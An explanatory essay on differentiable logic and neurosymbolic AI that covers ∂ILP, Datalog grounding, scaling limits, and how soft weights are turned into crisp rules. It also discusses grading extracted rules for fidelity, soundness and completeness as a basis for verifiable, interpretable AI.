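# What small-scale neurosymbolic methods teach about verifiable and interpretable AI

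## Logical rules, soft logic and the promise of checkable AI

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic logic. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large array of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers by gradient descent, which means taking small steps in the direction that reduces error on the examples. A symbolic system stores its knowledge as explicit statements, such as "a parent of a parent is a grandparent." Differentiable logic is the branch of neurosymbolic AI that learns such if-then statements by gradient descent. Its systems have mostly worked on small problems. They are relevant to AI safety because their designers hoped that people could read what a system had learned and that machines could check it.

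Stephen Muggleton founded the field of inductive logic programming (ILP) in 1991. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes its task as finding rules that, together with given background facts, yield all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. ILP systems can learn from very few examples, sometimes one. A laboratory robot that studied yeast genes used ILP to form its hypotheses. But ILP systems handle mislabelled examples badly and need clean symbols as input. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) at DeepMind tried to fix both weaknesses with ∂ILP, a version of ILP that gradient descent can train.

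### Facts, rules and grounding

Take a family of four in which Ann is a parent of Ben, Ben of Cara, and Cara of Dev:

```
parent(ann, ben)
parent(ben, cara)
parent(cara, dev)
```

The names in brackets are constants, which stand for individual things. The word in front of the brackets is a predicate, which names a property or relation. A system's vocabulary is the set of predicates it may use, and people usually fix it in advance. Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020) note in *Turning 30* that ILP has traditionally relied on experts to write background predicates by hand, which can be difficult and expensive. Some newer systems invent auxiliary predicates.

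A rule derives new facts from old ones:

```
grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
```

Capital letters are variables and the comma means "and". The part to the left of the arrow is the head, and it follows whenever everything in the body, to the right, holds. A rule may also mention its own head predicate, as the second of these two does:

```
ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Y)
ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y)
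```

These rules are written in Datalog, which *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog* (Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca, 1989) presents as a language for querying databases. Datalog has variables and constants but no function symbols. With a function symbol, a program could build father_of(ann), then father_of(father_of(ann)), and so on without end. Because Datalog has none, four people and three two-place predicates allow only 48 possible facts. Every Datalog query therefore terminates, but the same restriction means that some computations can't be expressed in Datalog.

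Forward chaining is the simplest way to run such rules. It applies them all, adds the facts that follow, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. In the family above, the first round makes each parent an ancestor of their child. The second adds ancestor(ann, cara) and ancestor(ben, dev), the third adds ancestor(ann, dev), and the fourth adds nothing, so the process stops. By the usual convention, any fact that the rules do not derive counts as false.

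Grounding means replacing the variables of a rule with every combination of constants. The grandparent rule has three variables, so with four people it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ground versions, of which only two have bodies that hold. In general, a rule with m variables over N constants has N^m ground versions (Krötzsch, 2016, *Database Theory*). With a thousand people, the grandparent rule would have a billion ground versions.

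### Replacing switches with weights

Now suppose that nobody has written the grandparent rule. A learner has the parent facts and one labelled example, grandparent(ann, cara), and it generates candidate rules from the vocabulary. Two of them might be:

```
A:  grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
B:  grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(Z, X), parent(Z, Y)
```

Candidate B is wrong because it describes siblings. The learner has to decide which candidates to switch on, which is hard when there are many. *Synthesizing Datalog Programs Using Numerical Relaxation* (Si, Raghothaman and colleagues, 2019) proves that this selection problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Gradient descent can't help directly because it needs small steps, and a switch is either on or off. Differentiable logic allows small steps by softening both the facts and the choice of rules.

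Each fact has a truth value between 0 and 1. Suppose an image classifier applied to a photo album assigns 0.9 to parent(ann, ben) and 0.8 to parent(ben, cara). ∂ILP computes "and" as a product, so rule A gives grandparent(ann, cara) the value 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If several people could be Z, ∂ILP uses the highest product.

Another version of "and" takes the smaller value, which would give 0.8 here. The Łukasiewicz version adds the two values and subtracts 1, with a floor at zero, which would give 0.7. Evans and Grefenstette chose the product because it provides gradient descent with a signal for adjusting both values. With the minimum, a small change to the larger value doesn't affect the result, so there is no signal for adjusting that value. With the Łukasiewicz version, there is no signal for either value when the two sum to less than 1. The product also did consistently better than the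 other two on the 20 small tasks where Evans and Grefenstette compared them.

A similar method softens the choice of rule. Each candidate gets a raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that sum to 1: the share of A is e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the scores. The system's answer is the average of the candidates' results, weighted by their shares. In this example, both scores start at 0 and the parent facts are treated as certain. Rule A gives grandparent(ann, cara) the value 1 and rule B gives it 0, so the answer is 0.5, while the label is 1. The slope of the usual loss (the negative logarithm of the answer) is −0.5 for a and +0.5 for b. One step of size 1 moves the scores to 0.5 and −0.5, which raises A's share to 0.73. A second step raises it to 0.82. ∂ILP assigns shares to pairs of rules, because its design allots two rules to every predicate, but the arithmetic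 is the same.

Si and colleagues' system, DIFFLOG, attaches an independent weight between 0 and 1 to each rule. The value of a derivation is the product of the weights of all the rule applications in it, and a fact takes the value of its best derivation. If the first ancestor rule has a weight of 0.8 and the recursive one 0.6, then ancestor(ann, ben) has the value 0.8, ancestor(ann, cara) has 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and ancestor(ann, dev) has 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288. In ordinary logic all three are true. Si and colleagues show that a fact's value is above zero exactly when plain Datalog can derive it using the rules with non-zero weight. Soft and ordinary logic therefore agree if every fact with a value above zero counts as true, but they can disagree if the cut-off is any higher.

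### What the rules were supposed to offer

The first attraction of ILP that Evans and Grefenstette list is that the learned program is "an explicit symbolic structure that can be inspected, understood, and verified". This combines two promises, that people can inspect and understand the program and that machines can verify it.

Papers throughout the field promise that people can understand logical rules. Cropper and Dumančić write that logic programs are easy to read because logic resembles natural language, and *DRUM* (2019), which presents a differentiable rule learner for large collections of facts, counts comprehensibility as an important advantage of rules. Evans and Grefenstette are more careful, conceding in a footnote that learned programs become less readable when they are large and contain many invented predicates. They maintain that even a complex program is easier to understand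 than a big block of numbers. That seems right, but such a program could still be too hard to understand for anyone to rely on their reading of it.

The promise of checkable AI rests on properties like Datalog's guaranteed termination. To check that the rules don't make anyone in the family records their own ancestor, a program can run forward chaining until it produces no new facts, then look for any fact of the form ancestor(X, X). It will finish, and its answer will be right for those records. The answer may not hold for other records. If a clerical error also made Ben a parent of Ann, the same two rules would produce ancestor(ann, ann). The check also covers only the crisp rules. If the deployed system is the soft model they were extracted from, a further argument is needed to show that the result applies to that model.

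### Five ways to grade a set of rules

Researchers evaluate extracted rules with several measures, whose names are easy to confuse. Accuracy measures how well the rules match the correct answers, while fidelity measures how well they match the model they describe. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) defines fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the extracted description and the network agree.

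Soundness and completeness also compare rules with a model, but across every possible dataset. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) defines both. Here R(D) denotes the facts that the rules derive from a dataset D, and M(D) the facts that the model predicts from it.

- The rules are sound if R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every D, so that they never derive a fact the model does not predict.
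- They are complete if M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every D, so that they derive every fact the model predicts.
- They are faithful if they are both.

Wang and colleagues observe that many earlier papers claimed only informally that the rules "approximate" or "explain" the model. They think this is inadequate when the rules are used for a safety-critical purpose or to meet a legal duty to explain.

"Completeness" has other meanings in related work. In ILP, a hypothesis is complete if it yields all the positive training examples. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, a 2023 survey by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, defines completeness as the share of inputs that the rules cover. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the terms "fidelity" and "completeness" because the literature often uses them for agreement with the training data rather than with the network.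 A paper can therefore report "complete" rules without showing anything about the network.

The weighted ancestor rules show how far the grades can diverge. Suppose an engineer deploys them as a model that reports a fact only when its value exceeds 0.3. The model then recognises parents and grandparents as ancestors and misses everyone further back. Here are three candidate descriptions of it, graded on all ordered pairs of people in a single line of descent:

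| Rules offered as a description | Accuracy, 4 people | Fidelity, 4 people | Fidelity, 10 people | Sound | Complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parents are ancestors | 81% | 88% | 92% | yes | no |
| Parents and grandparents are ancestors | 94% | 100% | 100% | yes | yes |
| The two original rules, with recursion | 100% | 94% | 72% | no | yes |

The recursive rules are perfectly accurate and are what a person would hope to find, but they describe this model incorrectly because they derive ancestor(ann, dev), which the model does not predict. The faithful description is less accurate because it reproduces the model's mistake, which an auditor would want to see. Fidelity also depends on the test data. The recursive rules would score 100% on a family of three, and someone who saw only that score would not know that they score 72% on a family of ten.

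Real systems show a similar tension. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that converts a neural network into a complete list of rules. The full list has 100% fidelity to the network, so it has the same accuracy on test data and makes the same errors. A shorter list is easier to read but agrees with the network less often, although the first few rules account for most of the agreement.

Comprehensibility, the remaining grade, concerns people. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define it by size, as the number of rules and of conditions per rule. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, define it as the mean accuracy with which people can apply a program to new cases after studying it briefly and then losing sight of it. The two definitions can disagree. Rename the predicates in the ancestor rules:

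```
p(X, Y) ← q(X, Y)
p(X, Y) ← q(X, Z), p(Z, Y)
```

The size and every grade in the table are unchanged, but a reader now has to work out what p means. In experiments with family relations, Muggleton and colleagues found that people who could correctly name the relation got more questions about it right. Only a test on people measures understanding directly, though size is more tempting to use because it is easier to compute.

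### The steps an assurance has to cover

Someone who wants to trust a system because of its rules needs a five-step argument that runs from the raw input to the system's purpose. Success at one step does not make up for failure at another.

1. From data to symbols. Something has to turn a photograph or a scanned birth certificate into parent(ann, ben). This component, the labeling function, is often itself a neural network, and if it gets the parent wrong, flawless logic will derive the wrong grandparent. Nor is it easy to learn the symbols along with the rules. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) still lists as a challenge that neurosymbolic models need labels for the intermediate features, which people must supply.

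2. From weights to rules. Training ends with shares such as 0.82 and 0.18, and discretization has to make definite rules of them. *GLIDR* (2025) reports trying several recipes for this and finding that none worked best for every rule. One rule it extracted for "niece" seemed to fall between a niece's relation to an uncle and her relation to an aunt.

3. From rules to the model's behaviour. If the soft model stays in use, the rules have to be sound and complete for it, or at least one of the two, depending on what the user needs to know. This is not always possible. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) describes networks that, after unrestricted training, had no sound Datalog rules at all.

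4. From rules to a reader. Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard in 1988, which he called ultra-strong machine learning: the system must teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) draws the practical consequence that the test of a hypothesis's comprehensibility is whether people can use it correctly.

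5. From specification to intent. A specification is a formal statement of the property a system must have. Suppose that a program divides estates, and that a machine proves it never pays anyone who is not a descendant according to the parent facts. If the law counts adopted children and the predicate covers only biological ones, the proof is valid and the wrong people inherit. The same gap faces much larger proposals, among them "guaranteed safe AI", which asks for a proof that a system meets a formal safety specification within a formal model of the world.

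## How far differentiable logic scaled, and at what cost

An assurance can rest on learned rules only if a system can learn those rules. ∂ILP learns fairly complex rules, but only in very small domains, such as the numbers from 0 to 10. Later systems handle tens of thousands of constants, but most of them either learn much simpler rules or use rules written by people and train only the neural network that supplies the facts.

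### Templates and weighted pairs

For each task, Evans and Grefenstette wrote a template that generates the rules ∂ILP chooses among. The template sets how many variables a rule's body may add to those in the head, whether the body may use predicates that the system is still learning, which auxiliary predicates the system may invent, and how many rounds of forward chaining the system runs. Every rule has exactly two conditions and contains no constants.

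Their worked example is the ancestor problem under other names. Four constants stand in a line, like Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev, and the learner sees the six true ancestor pairs and the ten false ones. The template for the first rule allows no extra variable and only the parent predicate, which leaves 8 candidates. The template for the second allows one extra variable and requires the ancestor predicate in the body, which leaves 58. ∂ILP puts a weight on every pairing of a first rule with a second, 8 × 58 = 464 weights in all. Training then works as follows:

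1. Every possible fact gets a slot. The slot holds 1 if the fact is in the data and 0 otherwise.
2. For each of the 464 pairs, the system applies both rules to the current values and keeps the higher result for each fact.
3. It averages the 464 results, weighting each by its softmax share.
4. It merges the average y with the old value x as x + y − xy, which never lowers a value or pushes it above 1.
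5. After three rounds of this, it compares the ancestor values with the labels, and gradient descent adjusts the weights.

When training ends, the rules with large enough shares become the learned program.

Giving each rule its own weight would need only 8 + 58 = 66 weights. Evans and Grefenstette tried this first but reluctantly gave it up because the simpler model got stuck on harder tasks. Two rules for the same predicate overwrote each other's results, losing information the learner needed.

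They also call the need for templates the key weakness of ILP systems, including their own. Their templates specify less of the solution than those of Metagol, a symbolic ILP system whose templates specify where each variable goes. They avoided handwritten templates by testing automatically generated ones, but this required a large cluster of machines.

### Why memory runs out

With c constants, a two-place predicate has c² possible facts, and a rule with one extra variable, such as the grandparent rule, has c³ combinations of constants to check. An ordinary Datalog engine avoids most of this work by storing only the facts that hold, whereas ∂ILP reserves space for every combination, even those that nothing in the data supports.

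For each combination and each pair of rules, ∂ILP stores three numbers: the values of the two conditions and their product. Evans and Grefenstette therefore put the largest block of memory at 3 × n × c × k numbers, where n is the number of possible facts and k the number of rule pairs. In the ancestor task, n is about 2c² and k is 464. At four bytes per number, the formula gives these amounts:

| Constants | Possible facts per two-place predicate | Combinations per rule | Memory for the ancestor task |
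| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 11 MB |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 11 GB |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 11 TB |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 1 trillion | 11,000 TB |

∂ILP limits predicates to at most two places because a three-place predicate would raise the exponent again, to c⁴ for a rule with one extra variable.

### Twenty small tasks

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 tasks from arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs, with 200 random sets of starting weights for each. On eleven tasks every run found rules that worked on new data, and on four more over 90% of runs did. The success rate was 70% for "uncle", about 50% for two other tasks, and 10% for Fizz (finding numbers divisible by 3). For Buzz (finding numbers divisible by 5), the paper's text gives 30%, but its table of 200 runs gives 14%. Buzz was also the only task where computing "and" as the minimum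 did better than using the product, with a success rate of 35%. To help with Buzz, ∂ILP was given the "add two" and "add three" predicates it had invented for Fizz.

Repeated runs can make up for these low success rates. Evans and Grefenstette suggest running the learner perhaps 100 times and keeping the program with the lowest training error. At a success rate of 10%, the chance that 100 independent runs all fail is below 1 in 30,000. The successful runs on Fizz learned rules from the numbers 0 to 6, and those rules hold for numbers of any size. The programmer Joel Grus trained an ordinary neural network on Fizz-Buzz with numbers above 100, and it failed on the numbers below 100. ∂ILP cannot memorise single numbers, so it has to generalise, but it could still learn a wrong general rule if the template permits one that fits the few training examples.

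∂ILP also tolerated errors in the data, which was one of the reasons for building it. With 10% of the labels flipped, its mean squared error was at most 0.005 on five of the six tasks that Evans and Grefenstette tried. But they did not test it on larger standard datasets such as Mutagenesis, WebKB and IMDB, because it needed too much memory. It also could not solve a chess problem that Metagol can, because the problem needs three-place predicates.

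Newer learners of this kind still work on much the same problems. In *ANDRE*, Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) report that their system finds the correct rules for ten classic tasks, including "grandparent" and "less than". They also test it on knowledge bases they call large-scale. One of these, the medical collection UMLS, has only 135 entities in the version that earlier work used. They acknowledge that the system may struggle with deeply nested rules.

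### Larger graphs through simpler rules

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between pairs of entities, and the common ones have thousands of entities. Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, introduced Neural LP, which can learn from such graphs because it considers only chain-shaped rules:

```
query(Y, X) ← R2(Y, Z), R1(Z, X)
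```

The grandparent rule is a chain, meaning that each condition shares a variable with the next, so applying the rule means following links from X to Y. Neural LP represents each relation as a matrix with a 1 wherever the fact holds, and each person as a vector with a single 1. Multiplying the parent matrix by Cara's vector gives Ben's vector. Multiplying by the matrix again gives Ann's, so Ann is Cara's grandparent.

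This saves a great deal of memory. WN18, a graph of word meanings, has 40,943 entities, so c³ is about 69 trillion, but the matrices hold only 106,088 facts and sparse multiplication skips the zeros. Neural LP also needs fewer weights. FB15K, a graph of general facts, has 1,345 relations and so allows 1.8 million chains of length two. ∂ILP's approach would need at least one weight for every chain, while Neural LP assigns one to each relation at each step, or about 2,700 per query. Even so, Yang and colleagues narrowed the choice to 128 relations per query on FB15K and limited rules to two conditions on both graphs. Neural LP did learn accurate chains of six to eight steps in a synthetic task on a 16-by-16 grid.

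Neural LP learns only chain rules, and many rules are not chains. "A grandparent who is a doctor" needs a side condition on one person. The even numbers need a one-place predicate and a rule that refers to itself, and Neural LP supports neither. In the comparison by Sharifi and colleagues, it fully solved three of the ten classic tasks and scored zero on three others, including "odd" and "even". DRUM keeps the chain shape and changes how the model scores the chains. *GLIDR* describes the field as a trade-off between methods like ∂ILP, which can represent complex rules but run out of memory, and methods like Neural LP and DRUM, which scale much further but restrict the syntax of the rules.

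The measure of success also changes on the larger graphs. Neural LP returns a ranked list of candidates, and a common measure is how often the right answer is in the top ten. On UMLS, this happened for 92% to 93% of queries. That would be good for a search tool, but a guarantee requires knowing whether a particular fact follows.

Neural theorem provers, which Rocktäschel and Riedel proposed in 2016, instead work backwards from a goal through rule templates to find facts that would prove it. Each symbol is a vector, so "grandfather" can partly match "grandparent", and training adjusts the vectors and the rules together. But almost any fact can match a goal to some degree, which multiplies the proofs to consider. On small benchmarks, results against Neural LP are mixed. In the comparison by Sharifi and colleagues, a neural theorem prover reached 100% accuracy on one relation in Nations, a dataset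 about countries, where Neural LP reached 50%. On another relation, it reached 38% against Neural LP's 75%. It did worse at ranking candidates. On UMLS, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer was 0.30 for the neural theorem prover, 0.67 for Neural LP and 0.77 for ANDRE.

A system can also keep richer rules and ground only part of the problem. Shindo, Nishino and Yamamoto (2021), in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples*, use the training examples to discard unpromising rules early, then work backwards from the examples to find which facts matter. For example, when showing that 6 is even with a rule that adds two each time, the calculation leaves out 3 and 5. They also replace the weights on pairs of rules with several sets of weights on single rules. According to *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025), full grounding does not scale,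 and most systems use ad hoc heuristics to decide what to ground. A bad heuristic can leave out a fact that a correct derivation needs.

### Faster engines for rules that people write

Much recent work moves the logic onto graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that already train neural networks. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) presents a Datalog engine that does this. It was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop, an earlier engine that runs the logic on ordinary processors, and more than 100 times as fast on some problems. Training sped up less, by 1.2 to 16 times, because Lobster does not speed up the neural network's share of the work. Training time fell from 41 hours to 32 on Pathfinder, a task that involves deciding whether dashes connect two dots in an image.

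People write Lobster's rules, between 2 and 28 per task, and training adjusts only the network that turns images or text into facts. The Pathfinder program defines a path the same way the ancestor rules define an ancestor. To simplify the probability calculation, Lobster tracks only the most likely derivation of each fact in most tasks. If a fact has two independent derivations, each with probability 0.6, its true probability is 0.84, but this method gives it 0.6. Biberstein and colleagues find that one derivation is enough for many programs.

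*DPNL* (2026) lists three other engines that use GPUs, KLAY, Dolphin and DeepLog, and observes that such work mainly speeds up the execution of neurosymbolic computations. *XLOG* (2026), a company whitepaper by Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, describes an engine that also includes a version of differentiable ILP. This version uses a sparse format that avoids ∂ILP's cubic growth, but it is still in beta and was not used in the whitepaper's main test, on surveillance video. A separate rule search in the same engine learned from 32,360 video records of pairs of people. It found that a meeting starts when both people are active and close together. This rule is no more complex than "grandparent", although the dataset is far larger than ∂ILP's.

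Logic without gradients runs at a much larger scale than differentiable logic. On graphs with 1.2 million edges, XLOG counted triangles 5.5 times as fast as Soufflé, a leading Datalog engine for CPUs, but Soufflé was slightly faster at 150,000 edges. The bottleneck is therefore in learning rules by gradient descent. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) reports the memory use of a system that learns how actions change the world. On a delivery problem, the system used 16 GB of GPU memory with 105 objects and ran out of memory on a 24 GB card with 150.

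The same paper points out a way around the limit. Rules with variables do not depend on the number of objects, so a system can learn them on small problems and apply them unchanged to large ones. This works if the small problems contain cases that rule out narrower rules. For example, the rule "parents and grandparents are ancestors" would fit data from only three generations of a family just as well as the recursive rules would.

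### The case for small domains

Defenders of these methods can reply that scale is the wrong test. Assurance matters most where mistakes are dangerous, and some systems of that kind have a small, fixed vocabulary. A railway signalling system, for instance, has a known list of tracks, signals and switches. With 100 constants, a problem like the ancestor task would fit on a single GPU. Such domains may also offer few failures to learn from. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists learning from little data among ILP's main strengths, along with rules that people can inspect.

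How well this reply holds depends on the domain. It holds poorly for autonomous driving, which Sharifi and colleagues name, along with aviation, as a safety-critical use of ILP. Traffic rules may need few predicates, but a car meets an open-ended variety of objects, and a neural network has to decide which predicates apply to them. The reply holds much better for railway signalling, but engineers can write those rules themselves, so it is less clear what learning adds.

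On the surveillance videos, handwritten meeting rules have a published F1 score of 0.735. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. XLOG's learned rule scored 0.733, and WOLED, another rule learner, scored 0.887. Dubrovin and colleagues warn against ranking these figures because the tests differed in several ways. Still, the figures make it plausible that a learner can improve on experts within a vocabulary the experts chose. This does not extend to a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can list in advance what its users will ask about.

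## Turning soft weights into crisp rules

Training a differentiable logic system produces weights, which must be converted into definite rules before anyone can read or check them as a program. The two simplest methods are argmax, which keeps only the candidate with the largest weight, and thresholding, which keeps every candidate whose weight exceeds a cut-off. Either method can change the model's answers, even when the model has only three rules.

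### Three rules and a cut-off

Suppose that a model guesses whether two people in a register are related, and that training has given its candidate rules these shares:

```
A (0.4):  related(X, Y) ← same_surname(X, Y)
B (0.3):  related(X, Y) ← same_address(X, Y)
C (0.3):  related(X, Y) ← same_birthplace(X, Y)
```

A rule fires when its body holds. The model adds up the shares of the rules that fire and outputs "true" if the total exceeds 0.5.

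| Rules that fire | Total | Soft model | Argmax (keep A) | Threshold of 0.1 (keep all) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | false | false | false |
| Only A | 0.4 | false | true (wrong) | true (wrong) |
| Only B, or only C | 0.3 | false | false | true (wrong) |
| A and B, or A and C | 0.7 | true | true | true |
| B and C | 0.6 | true | false (wrong) | true |
| All three | 1.0 | true | true | true |

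There are eight combinations in all. Argmax departs from the soft model in two of them and thresholding in three. The model has in effect learned "at least two of the three", which no selection from the candidates can express. An exact translation needs three new rules:

```
related(X, Y) ← same_surname(X, Y), same_address(X, Y)
related(X, Y) ← same_surname(X, Y), same_birthplace(X, Y)
related(X, Y) ← same_address(X, Y), same_birthplace(X, Y)
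```

If one share were above 0.5, argmax would be exact, because that rule alone would determine the answer. But this holds only for a single choice of rule, applied once to facts that are definitely true or false. In the weighted ancestor model described earlier, both rules had weights above 0.5, yet the crisp rules derived a fact that the weighted model did not, because each extra generation multiplied the score by another weight. Rounding the facts can cause the same mismatch. If an image classifier gives two facts a value of 0.6 each, both round to "true" and a rule that needs both will fire, but their soft product is only 0.36.

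### Entropy as a warning sign

In ∂ILP, Evans and Grefenstette keep every rule with a share above 0.1, a threshold they call arbitrary. If eleven candidates had equal shares, none would pass and the extracted program would be empty.

They also measure the "fuzziness" of a solution by its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each candidate's share of the weight. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the weight and highest when the shares are equal. Shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have an entropy of 1.57 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three candidates. Shares of 0.82 and 0.18 have an entropy of 0.68 bits.

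On tasks with error-free data, ∂ILP reached zero entropy unless training got stuck in a local minimum, a poor solution that no small change to the weights improves. At zero entropy only one candidate is left, so argmax and thresholding give the same program, and discretizing the model does not change what it computes.

Low entropy does not show that a rule is right. Evans and Grefenstette point out that if every label for "even" is flipped, ∂ILP learns a rule for the odd numbers, with zero entropy. In their experiments with partly mislabelled data, they measured test error by running the model with its soft weights, so the results do not show how well the extracted rules work.

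### Millions of gates

Felix Petersen and colleagues proposed logic gate networks in 2022 to make image classifiers run efficiently, since chips execute logic gates directly. These networks also test discretization at a much larger scale than ∂ILP, because they involve millions of choices rather than only a few.

A logic gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1. There are four possible input pairs and so 2⁴ = 16 possible gates, including AND, OR and two that output a constant 0 or 1. During training, each neuron has a score for every gate. As in ∂ILP, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the neuron outputs the weighted average of the 16 gates' outputs, with AND computed as a product. After training, argmax keeps only each neuron's highest-scoring gate. The neurons in the last layer form one group per class, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

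A neuron that weights AND at 0.6 and OR at 0.4 outputs 0.4 on the inputs 1 and 0 during training. After argmax selects AND, it outputs 0 on the same inputs. The next layer therefore receives a different number, and these differences can grow or cancel out over later layers.

In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in accuracy between a soft network and its crisp version, which they call the discretization gap. They report that it can reach about 3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On handwritten digits and similar black-and-white images, it was below 0.4 percentage points. Deeper networks had larger gaps. In a network of 12 layers with 256,000 neurons each, about half the neurons were roughly as far from crisp after training as randomly initialised ones, and most of these were in the early layers.

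Their remedy changes how the network trains:

1. For each neuron, the method adds random noise to the 16 scores.
2. It picks the gate with the highest noisy score and uses that gate alone to compute the network's answer.
3. It then adjusts the scores as if the neuron had used a soft mixture, because a hard choice has no useful slope.

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so each gate is selected with a probability equal to its share. A gate with a share of 0.6 runs alone 60% of the time, and the rest of the network trains on its crisp output.

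This cut the gap by 98% and left no undecided neurons. Training also reached the same accuracy 4.5 times as fast. Yousefi and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the noise itself. They prove that adding it to a soft network changes the average loss to approximately

loss + (π² / 12τ²) × curvature

where τ is a setting called the temperature and the curvature is the trace of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Training therefore favours flat regions, where moving a share from 0.6 to 1 does less harm. When they added noise but kept the soft mixture, the gap shrank. Hard choices shrank it further but slowed training slightly.

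A network can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. The crisp networks in these experiments classified about 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while Pavlov (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, cites 86.29% for a later design by Petersen and colleagues with 61 million gates.

### Near-certain gates, poor network

Gerlach (2026) proves in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that argmax is not always safe, even when every gate is nearly certain and training could not improve the soft network.

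His proof constructs such a network. Suppose a label is 1 with probability 0.64 and 0 otherwise, and the network must predict it with a single number. Under squared error, the best prediction is 0.64. The network has 100 gates and outputs 0.64 times the number of gates that output 1. Each gate has a share of 0.99 for "always 0" and 0.01 for "always 1". In the soft network, each gate outputs 0.01, so the outputs add up to 1 and the prediction is 0.64. Argmax sets every gate to "always 0", so the crisp network predicts 0. Its expected squared error is 0.64² = 0.4096 higher than that of a crisp network with one gate set to "always 1", which would predict 0.64.

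Making each gate more certain does not help if the number of gates grows too. With a million gates, each 99.9999% certain, the soft network still predicts 0.64 and argmax still gives 0. Each gate's rounding error is tiny, but the errors are all in the same direction, so they add up. The total error stays the same even as the entropy of each gate approaches zero.

Gerlach calls this damage the discrete optimality gap, which is how much worse the argmax network does than the best possible crisp network. It differs from the discretization gap, which compares the argmax network with the soft network it came from. A badly trained soft network could be converted without loss and still be far worse than the best crisp network. The discretization gap can be negative if rounding improves the model.

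The construction is artificial, and the theorem does not show that ordinary training produces such networks. To study what happens in practice, Gerlach ran experiments on CIFAR-10 in which he fixed one gate at a time to its highest-weighted choice, left the rest soft, and measured the change in loss. The gate's entropy predicted this change poorly, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 depending on the layer and the network. The slope of the loss at the gate's output, multiplied by how far fixing the gate would move that output, predicted it better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.99.

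Choosing the gate with the best estimate out of the 16 for each neuron worked badly. In six of the eight layers tested, the estimate correlated negatively with the result. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is reasonable for small changes in a neuron's output. The gate with the largest weight usually gives almost the same output as the soft mixture, but the gate with the best estimate often gives a very different one.

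A method that is sounder in principle fixes the gates one at a time, choosing for each the option with the lowest expected loss when the remaining gates are drawn at random according to their shares. In the 100-gate example, this would set one gate to "always 1" and the rest to "always 0", which is optimal. But calculating the expected loss exactly requires averaging over every possible combination of choices for the remaining gates, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of gates.

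Gerlach also compared several times at which to make the gates crisp. These are the accuracies of the final crisp networks:

| When gates become crisp | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After training | 64.6% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| All at once, partway through training | 66.4% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| Gradually, as each gate's entropy settles | 64.1% | 68.5% | 60.0% |
| Gradually, when the estimated effect on the loss is good | 66.3% | 69.3% | 60.8% |

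Fixing everything at once worked about as well as the careful schedule. Gerlach takes this to mean that exposing the network to crisp computation during training is what matters. This fits the results of Yousefi and colleagues, whose networks also trained with hard gates.

### Learning rules that end up crisp

Designers of rule learners have tried the same approach. Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Differentiable Logic Machines* that ordinary training need not produce a crisp program, since a blend of rules may fit the data perfectly, as the "two of three" model could. They add that high-weight rules extracted from such a blend may fail on new cases.

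Like Neural LP, their system uses fewer weights by putting them on predicates instead of whole rules. Each "and" or "or" has two slots, and each slot has a softmax over the available predicates. Gumbel noise, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the model during training) and a falling temperature push each slot toward a single predicate. The temperature divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 1, scores of 1 and 0 give shares of 73% and 27%. At 0.1, the larger share is 99.995%, so replacing the softmax with argmax changes very little.

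Zimmer and colleagues tested the extracted rules themselves on family trees and graphs. With all three techniques, 95% of training runs produced rules that made no errors in testing, compared with 58% without the noise.

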